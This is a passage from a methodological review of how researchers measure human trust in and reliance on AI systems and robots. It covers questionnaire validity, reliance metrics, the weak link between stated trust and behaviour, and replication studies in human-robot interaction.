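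Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that theories of trust between people give independent grounds for separating trust from distrust. They also note that participants' positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative emotions correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. They reason that if distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the correlations should differ only in sign. However, a habit of picking high numbers would produce the same pattern, since it strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones. A better test would include positively and negatively worded statements on the same subject, such as "The system is honest" and "The system is deceptive", and check whether responses cluster by wording or by subject.

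### What a single score can hide

The choice of scoring matters most when trust and distrust rise together. Suppose one group sees an AI system's answers and another also sees a list of the errors it tends to make. The list makes people more confident in the system's ordinary answers and more wary of the listed kinds. Their average ratings might look like this:

| | Without the list | With the list |
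|---|---|---|
| Seven trust statements | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Five distrust statements | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Distrust statements after reversal | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Single score from all 12 | 4.42 | 4.42 |

The single score is the same, so a researcher using it would report that the list had no effect on trust. But being confident and wary in the right places is close to what a designer of oversight wants.

Wright and colleagues compared a single trust score with separate scores for trust and distrust in an experiment where 20 people classified possible threats with the help of a target-recognition system. In one condition, the system inferred missing parts of its reasoning from what the person did. In another, the person had to fill them in. The single score was significantly lower when people had to fill in the missing parts. With separate scores, the fall in trust was just short of significance, and distrust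 did not change significantly.

This result has a simpler explanation than the researchers' view that separate scores are more informative. Average trust fell from 5.16 to 4.50 and average distrust rose from 2.14 to 2.55, both consistent with a worse opinion of the system. The single score combined these changes, while each separate score used fewer questions and was therefore noisier. Separate scores are worth that loss of precision when trust and distrust might both rise or both fall. Reporting all three scores has no downside, provided the researchers name their main outcome in advance.

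### Validity with current AI

McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, view the single score more favourably. They ran four online studies in which participants read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app. The first two studies had 270 participants each. In one, half the participants read about a system that performed well and half about one that performed badly. In the other, the systems differed in integrity, meaning whether they worked fairly and in the user's interest. Scores on the Jian scale differed by d = 1.5 to 2.5 between the good and bad versions.

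These very large effects show that the scale distinguishes a good system from a bad one, as did the results from the chatbot and vehicle videos. Most experiments on explanations or interfaces look for effects several times smaller, and nobody has shown that the scale measures those accurately.

McGrath and colleagues also tested whether trust scores correlated with related attitudes. People who generally trust machines mostly gave higher scores. A general tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to trust in the AI system, although many theories assume a link. In the first two studies, statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the system. But the intention questions included "I would follow the system's recommendation", which is close to asking about trust again. Participants also answered both sets of questions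 in the same sitting, about a system they had only read about. These studies did not test whether trust scores predict behaviour.

They too found two clusters of answers, and "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both. They still judged the scale fit to measure trust, partly because its internal consistency was high. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, was about 0.94 for the full scale. Alpha runs from zero to one and rises with the number of questions and the average correlation between them.

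A high alpha cannot settle how many dimensions there are. Suppose the questions correlate at 0.75 within each cluster and 0.40 between clusters. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.56, and for 12 questions the standard formula then gives

α = (12 × 0.56) / (1 + 11 × 0.56) = 0.94.

Twelve questions that all correlated at 0.56 would give the same alpha. Scharowski and colleagues therefore have the stronger case in advising against a single score, at least until someone rules out a separate distrust dimension.

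The short form by McGrath and colleagues largely avoids this dispute. It keeps three statements, about being confident in the AI, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two further studies with about 180 people each, it distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the full scale did. Rating three statements takes only seconds, so researchers can repeat the short form during a task, whereas the full 12 would interrupt it. But it has no statement about distrust, so it cannot show that someone has become more wary as well as more confident.

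### What a score of five means

People often want to know whether users trust a system too little or too much, but a questionnaire can show this only if the absolute level of its scores is meaningful. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested the Jian scale for bias in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* and found that its ratings skew positive. They counted at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered.

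The reversed items may be part of the reason. In all four groups of the video experiment, the distrust ratings, once reversed, were about one point higher than the trust ratings. The flawless chatbot averaged 4.57 on trust and 2.31 on distrust, which reverses to 5.69. People may hesitate to call a machine deceptive or underhanded even when they have little confidence in it. Including the distrust items raises the single score by nearly half a point, so a rule such as "average trust must reach five before release" would partly depend on the questionnaire's wording.

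A bias that affects everyone equally cancels out when researchers compare two groups in the same study, but not when they compare studies that used different versions of the scale. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the validated questionnaires they use. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers use and alter the Jian scale, points out that changing a component can easily undermine a validated measure.

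Some changes to a questionnaire look harmless. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, replaced "automation" with the name of its system. It also treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, citing the questionnaire's original paper. Other studies use five response options where the original has seven. Changing "system" to "AI" could matter more, because respondents' opinions about AI in general may then affect their answers.

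The same wording can mean different things to different people. "The system provides security," for example, makes sense as a statement about a burglar alarm but is puzzling when applied to a chatbot. According to *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks*, testing whether groups interpret the construct in the same way is an important prerequisite for comparing their averages. Without such a test, a difference in scores between users of two systems may reflect how they read the questions.

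### A different scale, a different answer

If two questionnaires both measure trust, people who score high on one should score high on the other. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* with 129 students from four flight-simulator experiments. The students worked with an imperfect warning system and completed both the Jian scale and a scale based on the theory that trust in automation depends on what a system does, how it works and why its designers built it.

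The two scales were only weakly related. The trust statements in the Jian scale had small to medium links with all three parts of the other scale, but its distrust statements had none. In three of the four experiments, a change in the task, such as a heavier workload, significantly affected scores on one scale but not on the other. With about 30 people per experiment, some of those mismatches are probably due to chance.

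In the video experiment, by contrast, the distrust score correlated strongly (−0.78) with a different trust questionnaire, probably because Scharowski and colleagues showed people both very good and very bad AI. Any reasonable questionnaire will pick up that difference. The students all used the same kind of warning system, so their opinions differed less, and the two scales gave largely different results on those smaller differences. Many trust experiments study differences that small.

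Researchers can also choose a narrower scale. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) presents a nine-item questionnaire for defence systems that covers only how well users understand a system and how well they think it performs. It leaves out suspicion and integrity, but changes in its score are easier to interpret.

### Questions people cannot answer

Most questionnaires require a rating for every statement, even if the respondent thinks the statement makes no sense. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, tested three scales for trust in robots and added two options to each statement, "non-applicable to robots in general" and "non-applicable to this robot". The Jian scale was not one of the three.

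In their first study, 78 people read about a robot that took a wrong turn while guiding someone to a meeting, and later beckoned them away from the exit sign during a fire. Each person completed one of three questionnaires. Those who rated the robot's sincerity and ethics marked an average of 34% of the statements as not applicable to robots in general, and almost half marked the word "principled" this way. Nobody marked any statement this way on the questionnaire about intentions to rely on a robot, or on the one about how often it will do things such as malfunction or give feedback. On the questionnaire about how often it will do these things, however, people marked 15% of the statements as not applicable to this particular robot.

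These judgements changed with the story. In a second study with 126 people, those who read the fire story marked 19% of the sincerity and ethics statements as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 4% among those who read about a humanoid robot that broke a promise during a computer game. Dropping these statements would therefore lose information about robots that people treat as social.

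Half the participants in the second study had no "not applicable" option, and their average scores did not differ significantly from those of the other half. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues conclude that forced answers do not bias the total. But each comparison had only about 30 people per group, so the study could easily have missed a moderate bias. After the game story, for example, the average for sincerity and ethics was 3.43 with forced answers and 3.20 without, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8 on a seven-point scale.

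An unchanged average can also be hard to interpret. Statements that more people marked as not applicable also received more "neither disagree nor agree" answers from others. An average near the midpoint may therefore reflect moderate trust or people who didn't know how to answer. On the scale that asks for percentages, people tended to give 0% to statements that were often marked not applicable, which lowers the score when the statement describes something good.

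Another problem is that participants who thought the robot had no inner life gave ratings at opposite ends of the scale. In their explanations, some said they agreed strongly that the robot was genuine because they could not see how a robot could be disingenuous, while others said they gave low ratings because robots have no feelings. The Jian scale may have the same weakness, since its statements concern deception, integrity and intent. McGrath and colleagues picked its three best-performing statements, and none was about integrity.

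### What noise costs

*Trust in automated vehicles*, an overview of trust measures, defines reliability as how consistent a measure's results are. Formally, it is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. At a reliability of 0.80, the other 20% of the variation is noise caused by, for example, misread questions or careless clicks.

Noise weakens correlations by a known amount:

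observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Suppose the true correlation between trust and how often people accept an AI system's advice is 0.50. The trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, and the measure of acceptance, which comes from a handful of trials, has a reliability of 0.50. The expected correlation between the two measures is 0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.50) = 0.50 × 0.63 = 0.32. A study needs about 29 people for 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.50, and about 76 to detect one of 0.32. A team that plans for the true correlation will recruit too few people and may conclude that trust and acceptance are unrelated.

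Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how much noise may have weakened a correlation. In the video experiment, the reliabilities were 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust, and the observed correlation was −0.70. Dividing by √(0.94 × 0.88), or 0.91, gives −0.77, so random noise accounts for little of the gap between the observed correlation and a perfect −1. Both reliabilities are values of Cronbach's alpha, which counts a shift in all of a person's answers as consistency, even if the cause is a bad mood or a habit of picking high numbers.

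Measurement noise also makes differences between groups harder to detect. It increases the spread of scores within each group without changing the true difference between the averages, so Cohen's d is multiplied by the square root of the reliability. The number of people needed is the number for a perfect measure divided by the reliability. If d = 0.25 on a perfect measure, the usual 250 people per group become about 417 with a single improvised question whose reliability is 0.60. A scale whose reliability is 0.94 needs about 266, which is more than a third fewer.

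### What a trust scale is good for

The Jian scale works best for comparing randomly assigned groups within one study, where everyone answers the same wording about the same kind of system. A clear difference in scores then shows that the groups regard the system differently. Scoring trust and distrust separately helps show how their views differ, though wording may explain part of the split between the two scores. The short form can track one group over time, such as before and after a system fails.

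Scores are much less useful for deciding whether people trust a system the right amount. That requires comparing trust with how well the system performs, and ratings on a seven-point scale don't naturally correspond to error rates. Higher trust is also not necessarily better. In the video experiment, one chatbot got basic facts wrong, so its ideal trust score would have been close to one. Its average on the trust statements was 2.00, which is near that ideal.

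## Does stated trust predict what people do?

People's trust ratings only weakly predict how often they will follow a system. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged published correlations between trust ratings and reliance on automation and got about 0.15, which means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. One recent experiment with AI reports correlations of up to 0.95, but these are based on averages over many decisions, which can make a weak link look strong. How well trust predicts reliance also depends on how researchers measure reliance, and the simplest measures don't separate good judgement from overreliance.

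### Five measures of reliance

| Measure | What researchers record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the final answer matches the AI's | Whether the person would have given that answer anyway |
| Switching | How often the person adopts the AI's answer after first disagreeing | Whether the AI was right |
| Weight of advice | How far a numerical estimate moves towards the AI's | Whether the move improved the estimate |
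| Bets | Whether the person stakes money on the system | Whether the person would catch a particular error |
| Handing over | How often the person lets the system do the task | Other reasons for the choice, such as speed |

Weight of advice is the distance a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the gap between the two. If someone first values a car at $10,000, the AI suggests $14,000 and the person's final estimate is $11,000, the weight is 0.25. The ratio becomes erratic when the first estimate is already close to the advice.

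Bets give people a reason to report what they really expect. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants staked $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin flip. Someone who gives the robot a 55% chance makes the same bet as someone who gives it 99%, so the researchers multiplied each bet (+1 or −1) by a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Much of the score is still self-report because no money depended on the confidence rating, although the researchers call the measure strictly objective.

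The bets also depended on what people noticed. The average score fell by 3.4 points after the robot failed to grip the bottle, but hardly changed after it threw away a reusable flask. 42% of participants took that second mistake for a success.

Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, measured how often people handed a task to a partner. Participants had to identify emotions in photographs of faces, and could either answer themselves or let a partner answer, described as an AI, a robot or another person. Before they chose, the partner announced that it would need between 1 and 20 seconds for that photograph. Participants handed over less when the wait was longer, which may reflect impatience as much as distrust. The researchers also excluded 11 of the 100 participants because they never chose the partner and so might not have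 taken part sincerely, although someone who completely distrusted the partner would also never choose it.

### The same agreement rate from good and bad judgement

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 two-option questions with help from an AI system that is right on 80. Before seeing its advice, each of them is right on 60. Each person's initial answer matches the AI's on 56 questions, including 8 where both are wrong, and they keep those answers. They disagree with the AI on the other 44, of which the AI is right on 32 and wrong on 12. Anna and Ben each switch to the AI's answer on 24 of these 44.

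| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI when it is right | 23 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Switches to the AI when it is wrong | 1 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 80% |
| Switching after disagreement | 55% | 55% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 66% |

Anna and Ben have identical rates of agreement and switching, although Anna judges the advice much better. Measures of appropriate reliance show the difference. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) both use the 2023 scheme that counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. *Relative AI reliance*, the share of their own errors that people correct when the AI is right, is 72% for Anna and 47% for Ben. *Relative self-reliance*, the share of right answers that people keep when the AI is wrong,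 is 92% for Anna and 25% for Ben.

These measures can hide failures of oversight. Anna's relative self-reliance is 92%, yet she approves 9 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, 8 of them because she had made the same mistake herself. Designers therefore also need the overall rejection rate for wrong advice.

An overall score for appropriate reliance can also improve without people getting better at detecting errors. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised the score by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points but did not make people reject more of the wrong advice.

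### Comparison with the best possible choices

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. This ideal decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right, given everything visible on that question. The calculation uses four scores:

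1. The *baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer. For Anna and Ben it is 80%, the AI's accuracy.
2. The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the visible information always settles who is right, the ideal decision-maker errs only on the 8 shared mistakes and scores 92%.
3. The *constrained benchmark* is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the participant did. With 24 switches, all on questions where the AI is right, it is 84%.
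4. The last score is the participant's own, 82% for Anna and 66% for Ben.

The gap between 92% and 84% is the *reliance loss*, the cost of following the AI too rarely or too often. It is 8 points for both people. The rest is *discrimination loss*, the cost of following the AI on the wrong questions, and it is 2 points for Anna and 18 for Ben. (The paper divides both losses by the distance between baseline and benchmark, here 12 points, so that different tasks are comparable.)

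Under this definition, Ben follows the AI too rarely, since he switches to its answer in 24 of 44 disagreements and the ideal is 32. By the usual definition, he overrelies badly, because he accepts 17 of 20 wrong answers. Both descriptions are accurate. His main problem is that he can't tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice, and telling him to trust it less would not fix that.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Researchers who ran an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the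 participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers.

The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than its importance. When every question is different, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on questions of that kind. The main analysis therefore assumes that each question's outcome can be known in advance, which sets the benchmark too high and makes people look worse. The researchers also calculated a more cautious benchmark and reached the same conclusions.

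### Correlations across people

Patton's average of 0.15 comes from 25 correlations, which range from −0.23 to 0.71. They are not all independent. One article supplies five of them and about half of the total sample, apparently because the same 360 people are counted three times. Weighting all 25 by sample size gives an average of 0.16, which falls to 0.10 without that article. The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from six people, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97.

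Measurement noise lowers the observed correlation between stated trust and behaviour. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, 0.80 for trust ratings and 0.50 for behaviour, an observed correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a true one of about 0.24, which is still weak. But selective reporting probably raises the observed correlation. One article in the review gave a figure for its significant correlation but not for its non-significant one, so only the significant one entered the average.

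A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also found that the average correlation between trust and reliance across people was quite low. Patton and Wickens separately examined experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability increased both trust and reliance, though trust ratings rose twice as fast. Improving a system can therefore raise both, even if the people who trust it most are not the ones who rely on it most.

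The link is weak partly because people also consider how well they could do the task themselves. In Patton's own experiments, people used optional automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in their own ability. A confident expert and a nervous beginner may therefore give a system the same trust rating even though only the beginner will rely on it.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, but its figures are hard to reconcile. People checked factual claims with AI help, and trust correlated with agreement at 0.425 across all participants. The published statistics imply a sample of about 207. But the correlation was negative within each of the three conditions (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Both results can be true only if average trust and average agreement differed between conditions by roughly two standard deviations. A reversed score in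 one of the analyses could also explain the discrepancy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the same figures but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither the positive nor the negative correlations are safe to use.

### Why averaging first raises the correlation

The very high correlations come from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions each and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after every one. The study had three settings, two with 30 laypeople answering science questions and one with 20 doctors making diagnoses. For each setting, the researchers pooled the decisions in which the person first disagreed with the AI, grouped them by the latest trust rating, and calculated the switching rate at each trust level.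 Across trust levels, the correlation between trust and switching rate was between 0.80 and 0.95.

A much weaker link between trust and single decisions can produce correlations that high. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at 10, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5. The chance of switching then has a standard deviation of 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.10. A single decision is either a switch or not, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so trust correlates with single decisions at only 0.10/0.5 = 0.20.

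Now take the average of 30 decisions at each trust level. The variation due to trust stays the same, but the variance of everything else (0.24 for a single decision) shrinks by a factor of 30. The correlation becomes

0.10 / √(0.10² + 0.24/30) = 0.75.

With 100 decisions at each level, it would be 0.90. Averaging removes most of the variation that trust does not explain, but it does not make people more predictable.

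Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within a person. Someone who is generally distrustful supplies many of the low-trust decisions and few of the high-trust ones. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and explain that averages for each person were too noisy because some people made very few relevant decisions.

The study found that switching became more common as trust rose, but the rates are more useful to a designer than the correlation. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. If studies with more than 20 doctors find a similar gap, high trust would be a reasonable cue for an extra check. It would still predict individual decisions poorly, since even highly trusting doctors rejected about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses.

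Maehigashi and Yamada also averaged their data before testing how waiting time affects trust and reliance. In their second experiment, which used a physical robot, they turned data from 17 students into 80 group averages. They reported 87% power, treating the averages as if they were 80 independent observations.

### Ratings during and after the task

The same study compared two measures of trust. Participants rated their trust in their partner throughout the task, and afterwards completed a questionnaire about the partner's reliability and competence. In the first experiment, the two measures did not correlate significantly for the AI partner (−0.11) or the human partner (−0.16), but they did for the robot (0.40). In the second experiment, with the physical robot, the correlation was 0.64.

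Maehigashi and Yamada suggest that long waits seemed intolerable from an AI and unnatural from a person, so some participants rated those partners lower at the end. With about 30 people per condition, chance may explain much of the pattern. The 95% interval for the AI partner runs from −0.45 to 0.26, so a weak positive link is possible but a strong one is unlikely. Participants also never saw the partner's answers, so they had little to judge it on besides its speed. Even so, correlating reliance with a questionnaire at the end of a session could give a different result from correlating it with ratings taken during the session.

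### Choices, questionnaires and hormones

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) combined several measures in one experiment, reported in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (*Science Robotics*). According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. For half of them, the robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while for the other half it stayed motionless. The men chose an item for surviving on a desert island and ranked paintings, heard the robot's opinion, and could then change their answers. The robot behaved sensibly in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons.

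Trust ratings fell sharply with both versions of the robot. The robot's influence on decisions fell from 0.25 to 0.10, according to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. Oxytocin, a hormone usually linked to bonding, rose during the errors. When the expressive robot made the errors, higher oxytocin levels were associated with lower trust, which Topoglu and colleagues interpret as a sign of vigilance.

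The robot's influence may have fallen because its arguments got worse, rather than because people trusted it less. A sensible person follows bad arguments less often, whatever they think of the speaker. Researchers also can't score the choices as appropriate or inappropriate reliance, because a ranking of paintings has no right answer.

In exploratory analyses, trust predicted behaviour with the expressive robot but not with the motionless one. This is weak evidence of a real difference between the robots, because with 25 people per group and one pair of scores per person, even correlations of 0.5 and zero would not differ significantly. The errors always came last in the main experiment, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed to the changes. Additional analyses that varied the order gave only slight support for the hormone findings.

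### Adopting or abandoning a system

Most experiments show all participants the AI's advice, whether or not they want it. At work, someone who distrusts a system may never open it, or may turn it off after one bad error. Trust could strongly affect whether people use a system at all and still be a poor predictor of whether they follow a particular piece of advice.

There is little direct evidence that stated trust predicts what people do. Six of the correlations in Patton's review are between trust and how much people used automation they could switch on or off. They come from three studies of 6 to 23 people, range from −0.23 to 0.71, and average about 0.04 when weighted by sample size. McGrath and colleagues found stronger results, but for intentions to use a system that participants had only read about. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human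 experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because there were fewer social barriers to asking it. A proper test would measure trust when people first get access to a system and then record for months whether they keep using it.

Trust may also affect how closely people check a system. Patton argues that someone who has to depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and watch it more closely, which takes attention away from other tasks. Her review found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and visual monitoring, but that average comes from two studies with 41 people in total. A participant in *Show me the evidence* described the same tendency: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Designers of oversight often want this checking, and a rise in trust ratings could be an early sign that people are doing less of it.

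## What happened when studies were repeated

Researchers have rarely repeated experiments on trust in robots. Most of the repeats did not reproduce the original effect, although several were too small to be conclusive. In the most informative case, a team repeated one of its own studies with far more people.

### A team checks its own result

Ullman and Malle (2016), in *The Effect of Perceived Involvement on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied whether a person's sense of involvement with a robot is linked to how much they trust it. In 2021, with Salomi Aladia, they published an attempt to replicate one of their own trust experiments, which had only 42 participants. According to *Crisis Ahead?*, they had come to doubt its results because of the small sample and low power. They ran three new studies and used power analyses to set the sample sizes:

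1. a conceptual replication with a different robot and 140 people
2. a direct replication with the original robot and 200 people
3. an online comparison study with 396 people

All three failed to find most of the original results. The team concluded that its main finding must have been a false positive.

To help judge how far the data support that conclusion, the table gives the power of each follow-up, assuming that every study compared two equal groups. With 42 people, the original estimate had to reach about d = 0.62 to be significant. The table shows power if the true effect was that large, half as large, or smaller still.

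| True effect (d) | Power with 140 people | Power with 200 people | Power with 396 people | Chance that all three miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 95% | 99% | over 99% | almost zero |
| 0.31 | 44% | 59% | 87% | 3% |
| 0.20 | 21% | 29% | 51% | 27% |

On these assumptions, the follow-ups rule out an effect of d = 0.62 and make one of half that size unlikely. They can't rule out d = 0.20, so "false positive" slightly overstates the evidence. The distinction hardly matters to a designer, who has no reason to build on an effect that did not appear among 736 people.

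The last column also depends on the assumption that the effect is equally strong with a different robot and online. Without that assumption, only the direct replication can be used, and it would miss an effect of 0.31 about four times in ten.

### Repeats that were too small

Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, wanted to know whether people perform differently when a robot watches them. In what psychologists call *social facilitation*, an observer is supposed to speed people up on easy tasks and cause more errors on hard ones. Before using robots, the team tried to reproduce this effect with a human observer and failed twice.

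In the first attempt, 45 people matched coloured shapes on a tablet and then answered questions about a recorded story. Twenty of them had someone else sitting in the room. Speed, accuracy and recall did not differ significantly between the groups. But the shape task left little room for a difference, because people got 98% to 99% of the answers right and completed nearly all of the 200 rounds.

In the second attempt, 31 people did mental arithmetic for money. A supposed software glitch showed them each answer in advance, and the researchers inferred cheating from how long people left the answer on the screen and how fast they then replied. People seemed to cheat on 24% of the sums with an observer present and on 22% when alone. The team found no effect of a human observer, so they never ran the robot conditions.

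These two failures are weak evidence on whether social facilitation exists. Irfan and colleagues cite a 1983 meta-analysis of 241 studies whose average effects range from 0.03 to 0.36. Even if the true effect were 0.36, the first attempt would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting it, and the second about one in six. The observer's presence may also have failed to make people feel more observed. In the second attempt, people who were alone reported feeling *more* observed than people with an observer (2.69 against 1.75 on a five-point scale). Taking part in a study may make people feel watched even when they are alone.

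The older evidence is hardly more reliable. In 96 of the 241 studies, the experimenter was in the room during the "alone" condition. The meta-analysis estimated that 160 unpublished null results would be enough to cancel the finding that an audience slows people down on hard tasks. A common rule of thumb sets the minimum at 280 for a finding based on 54 effects.

*Crisis Ahead?* describes two more failed replications. One is by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), who tested *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that will please whoever is asking. Earlier research had found this effect with computers. They used a humanoid robot instead, expecting its stronger social cues to elicit the effect, and recruited 107 people on the basis of a power analysis. They found no significant effect. Even if they compared only two groups, the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.55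 or more, so it could easily have missed a modest one.

Wijnen and colleagues (2020) repeated the original trust study with a virtual-reality robot instead of a physical one and did not reproduce its results. Their study had 38 participants, which with two groups gives about a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium effect. People may also respond differently to a robot they see through a headset.

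*Faulty Robot HRI Study*, a student project, repeated a well-known experiment on whether people trust a robot that makes mistakes. It found no significant difference, again with a small sample.

### Results that held up, at least in part

*A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot* (Strait, Lier and colleagues, 2020) is the strongest success. In the Joint Simon task, two partners sit side by side, and each responds to only one kind of signal, such as one colour. People respond faster when their signal appears on their own side of the screen, even though its position is irrelevant. Psychologists have taken this as a sign that people keep track of their partner's part of the task. Strait and colleagues replaced the human partner with NAO, a small humanoid robot.

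The team built software and a physical set-up that let every laboratory reproduce the robot's behaviour exactly. It then ran the experiment in Germany (47 people), in the American Midwest (51) and on the US-Mexico border (72). The effect appeared at all three sites. The team did not test a second hypothesis, about how people perceive the robot, across all three sites because two of them lost data.

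The effect is replicable, but whether it reflects a social response to robots is still in dispute. On a closely related task, people showed the same pattern whether they sat next to another person or a Japanese waving cat, the mechanical figurine found in shop windows. The effect may therefore come from having any conspicuous object nearby.

*A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory*, by Bejarano and Williams, repeated a 2021 experiment that Williams had run with other colleagues. The theory holds that people can trust a robot's body and its identity (its name and voice) to different degrees. Participants watched a video of two small flying robots, a purple one called Bumble and a yellow one called Honey. Bumble flew off and either caused or discovered an air leak. The yellow robot then reported the leak, either in Honey's voice or in Bumble's, as if Bumble were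 using the yellow robot's body.

Bejarano and Williams suspected that the names had influenced the original results, since "Honey" may sound feminine and warm. They ran the same procedure online with 189 people and two pairs of names, Andrew and Tyler or Sarah and Lauren. The robots' apparent gender made no difference to trust. The three main findings of the original study fared as follows:

| Original finding | Result in the replication |
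|---|---|
| When a robot causes damage, its identity loses more trust than its body | Found again, for ratings of both reliability and capability |
| People trust the yellow body less than the identity inside it | Not found |
| Borrowing the yellow body makes it seem less reasonable to trust that body at all | Not found, though trust in the yellow body and its own identity fell |

The evidence for the first finding is strong. The data were about 100 times more likely if the effect exists than if it does not. Still, replicating one finding out of three is a partial success, although Bejarano and Williams describe their study as verifying key findings. They also found that people lost trust in the yellow body when it merely reported the damage. That result is new, and no one has yet tried to replicate it.

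Replications from the last two years are hard to find. A public register lists a replication of *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people open up to a robot over repeated conversations. Laban also led the replication, published in 2025, in which the participants were people who care for relatives or friends, and reported the same findings. This is encouraging, but a team that repeats its own study may carry over the same habits and blind spots. The study also concerns disclosure rather than trust.

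In a more typical recent experiment, *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues varied how autonomous a humanoid robot seemed. The change affected ratings of the robot's sincerity but little else. An isolated result like this needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

The last column below gives the effect each study had 80% power to detect, assuming two equal groups. The column does not apply to the joint Simon task, which compares responses within each person.

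| Replication | Subject | Type | People | Outcome | Detectable effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irfan and colleagues, first attempt | Effect of an observer | Conceptual, no robot | 45 | Not found | 0.9 |
| Irfan and colleagues, second attempt | Effect of an observer | Conceptual, no robot | 31 | Not found | 1.0 |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Pleasing the asker | Conceptual | 107 | Not found | 0.5 |
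| Wijnen and colleagues | Trust | Conceptual, virtual reality | 38 | Not found | 0.9 |
| Ullman, Aladia and Malle | Trust | Conceptual, different robot | 140 | Mostly not found | 0.5 |
| Ullman, Aladia and Malle | Trust | Direct | 200 | Mostly not found | 0.4 |
| Ullman, Aladia and Malle | Trust | Online comparison | 396 | Mostly not found | 0.3 |
| Strait and colleagues | Joint Simon effect | Conceptual, three sites | 47, 51 and 72 | Found at every site | n/a |
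| Bejarano and Williams | Trust in body and identity | Near-direct, new names and voices | 189 | One finding of three | 0.4 |

None of these studies tested advice from an AI system.

### Twenty-six people and a fire alarm

One of the best-known experiments on trust in robots is not in the table, because no direct replication seems to have been published. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide each of 26 people through a building. For half of them, the robot navigated badly. Smoke then filled the hallway, a fire alarm went off, and the robot pointed to an exit other than the door they had entered through. All 26 followed it. In further trials with a few people each, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

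Other researchers cite the study as proof that people overtrust robots, even after seeing one fail. Some use it as a precedent for their sample size, as Naderi and colleagues did in their construction-robot study.

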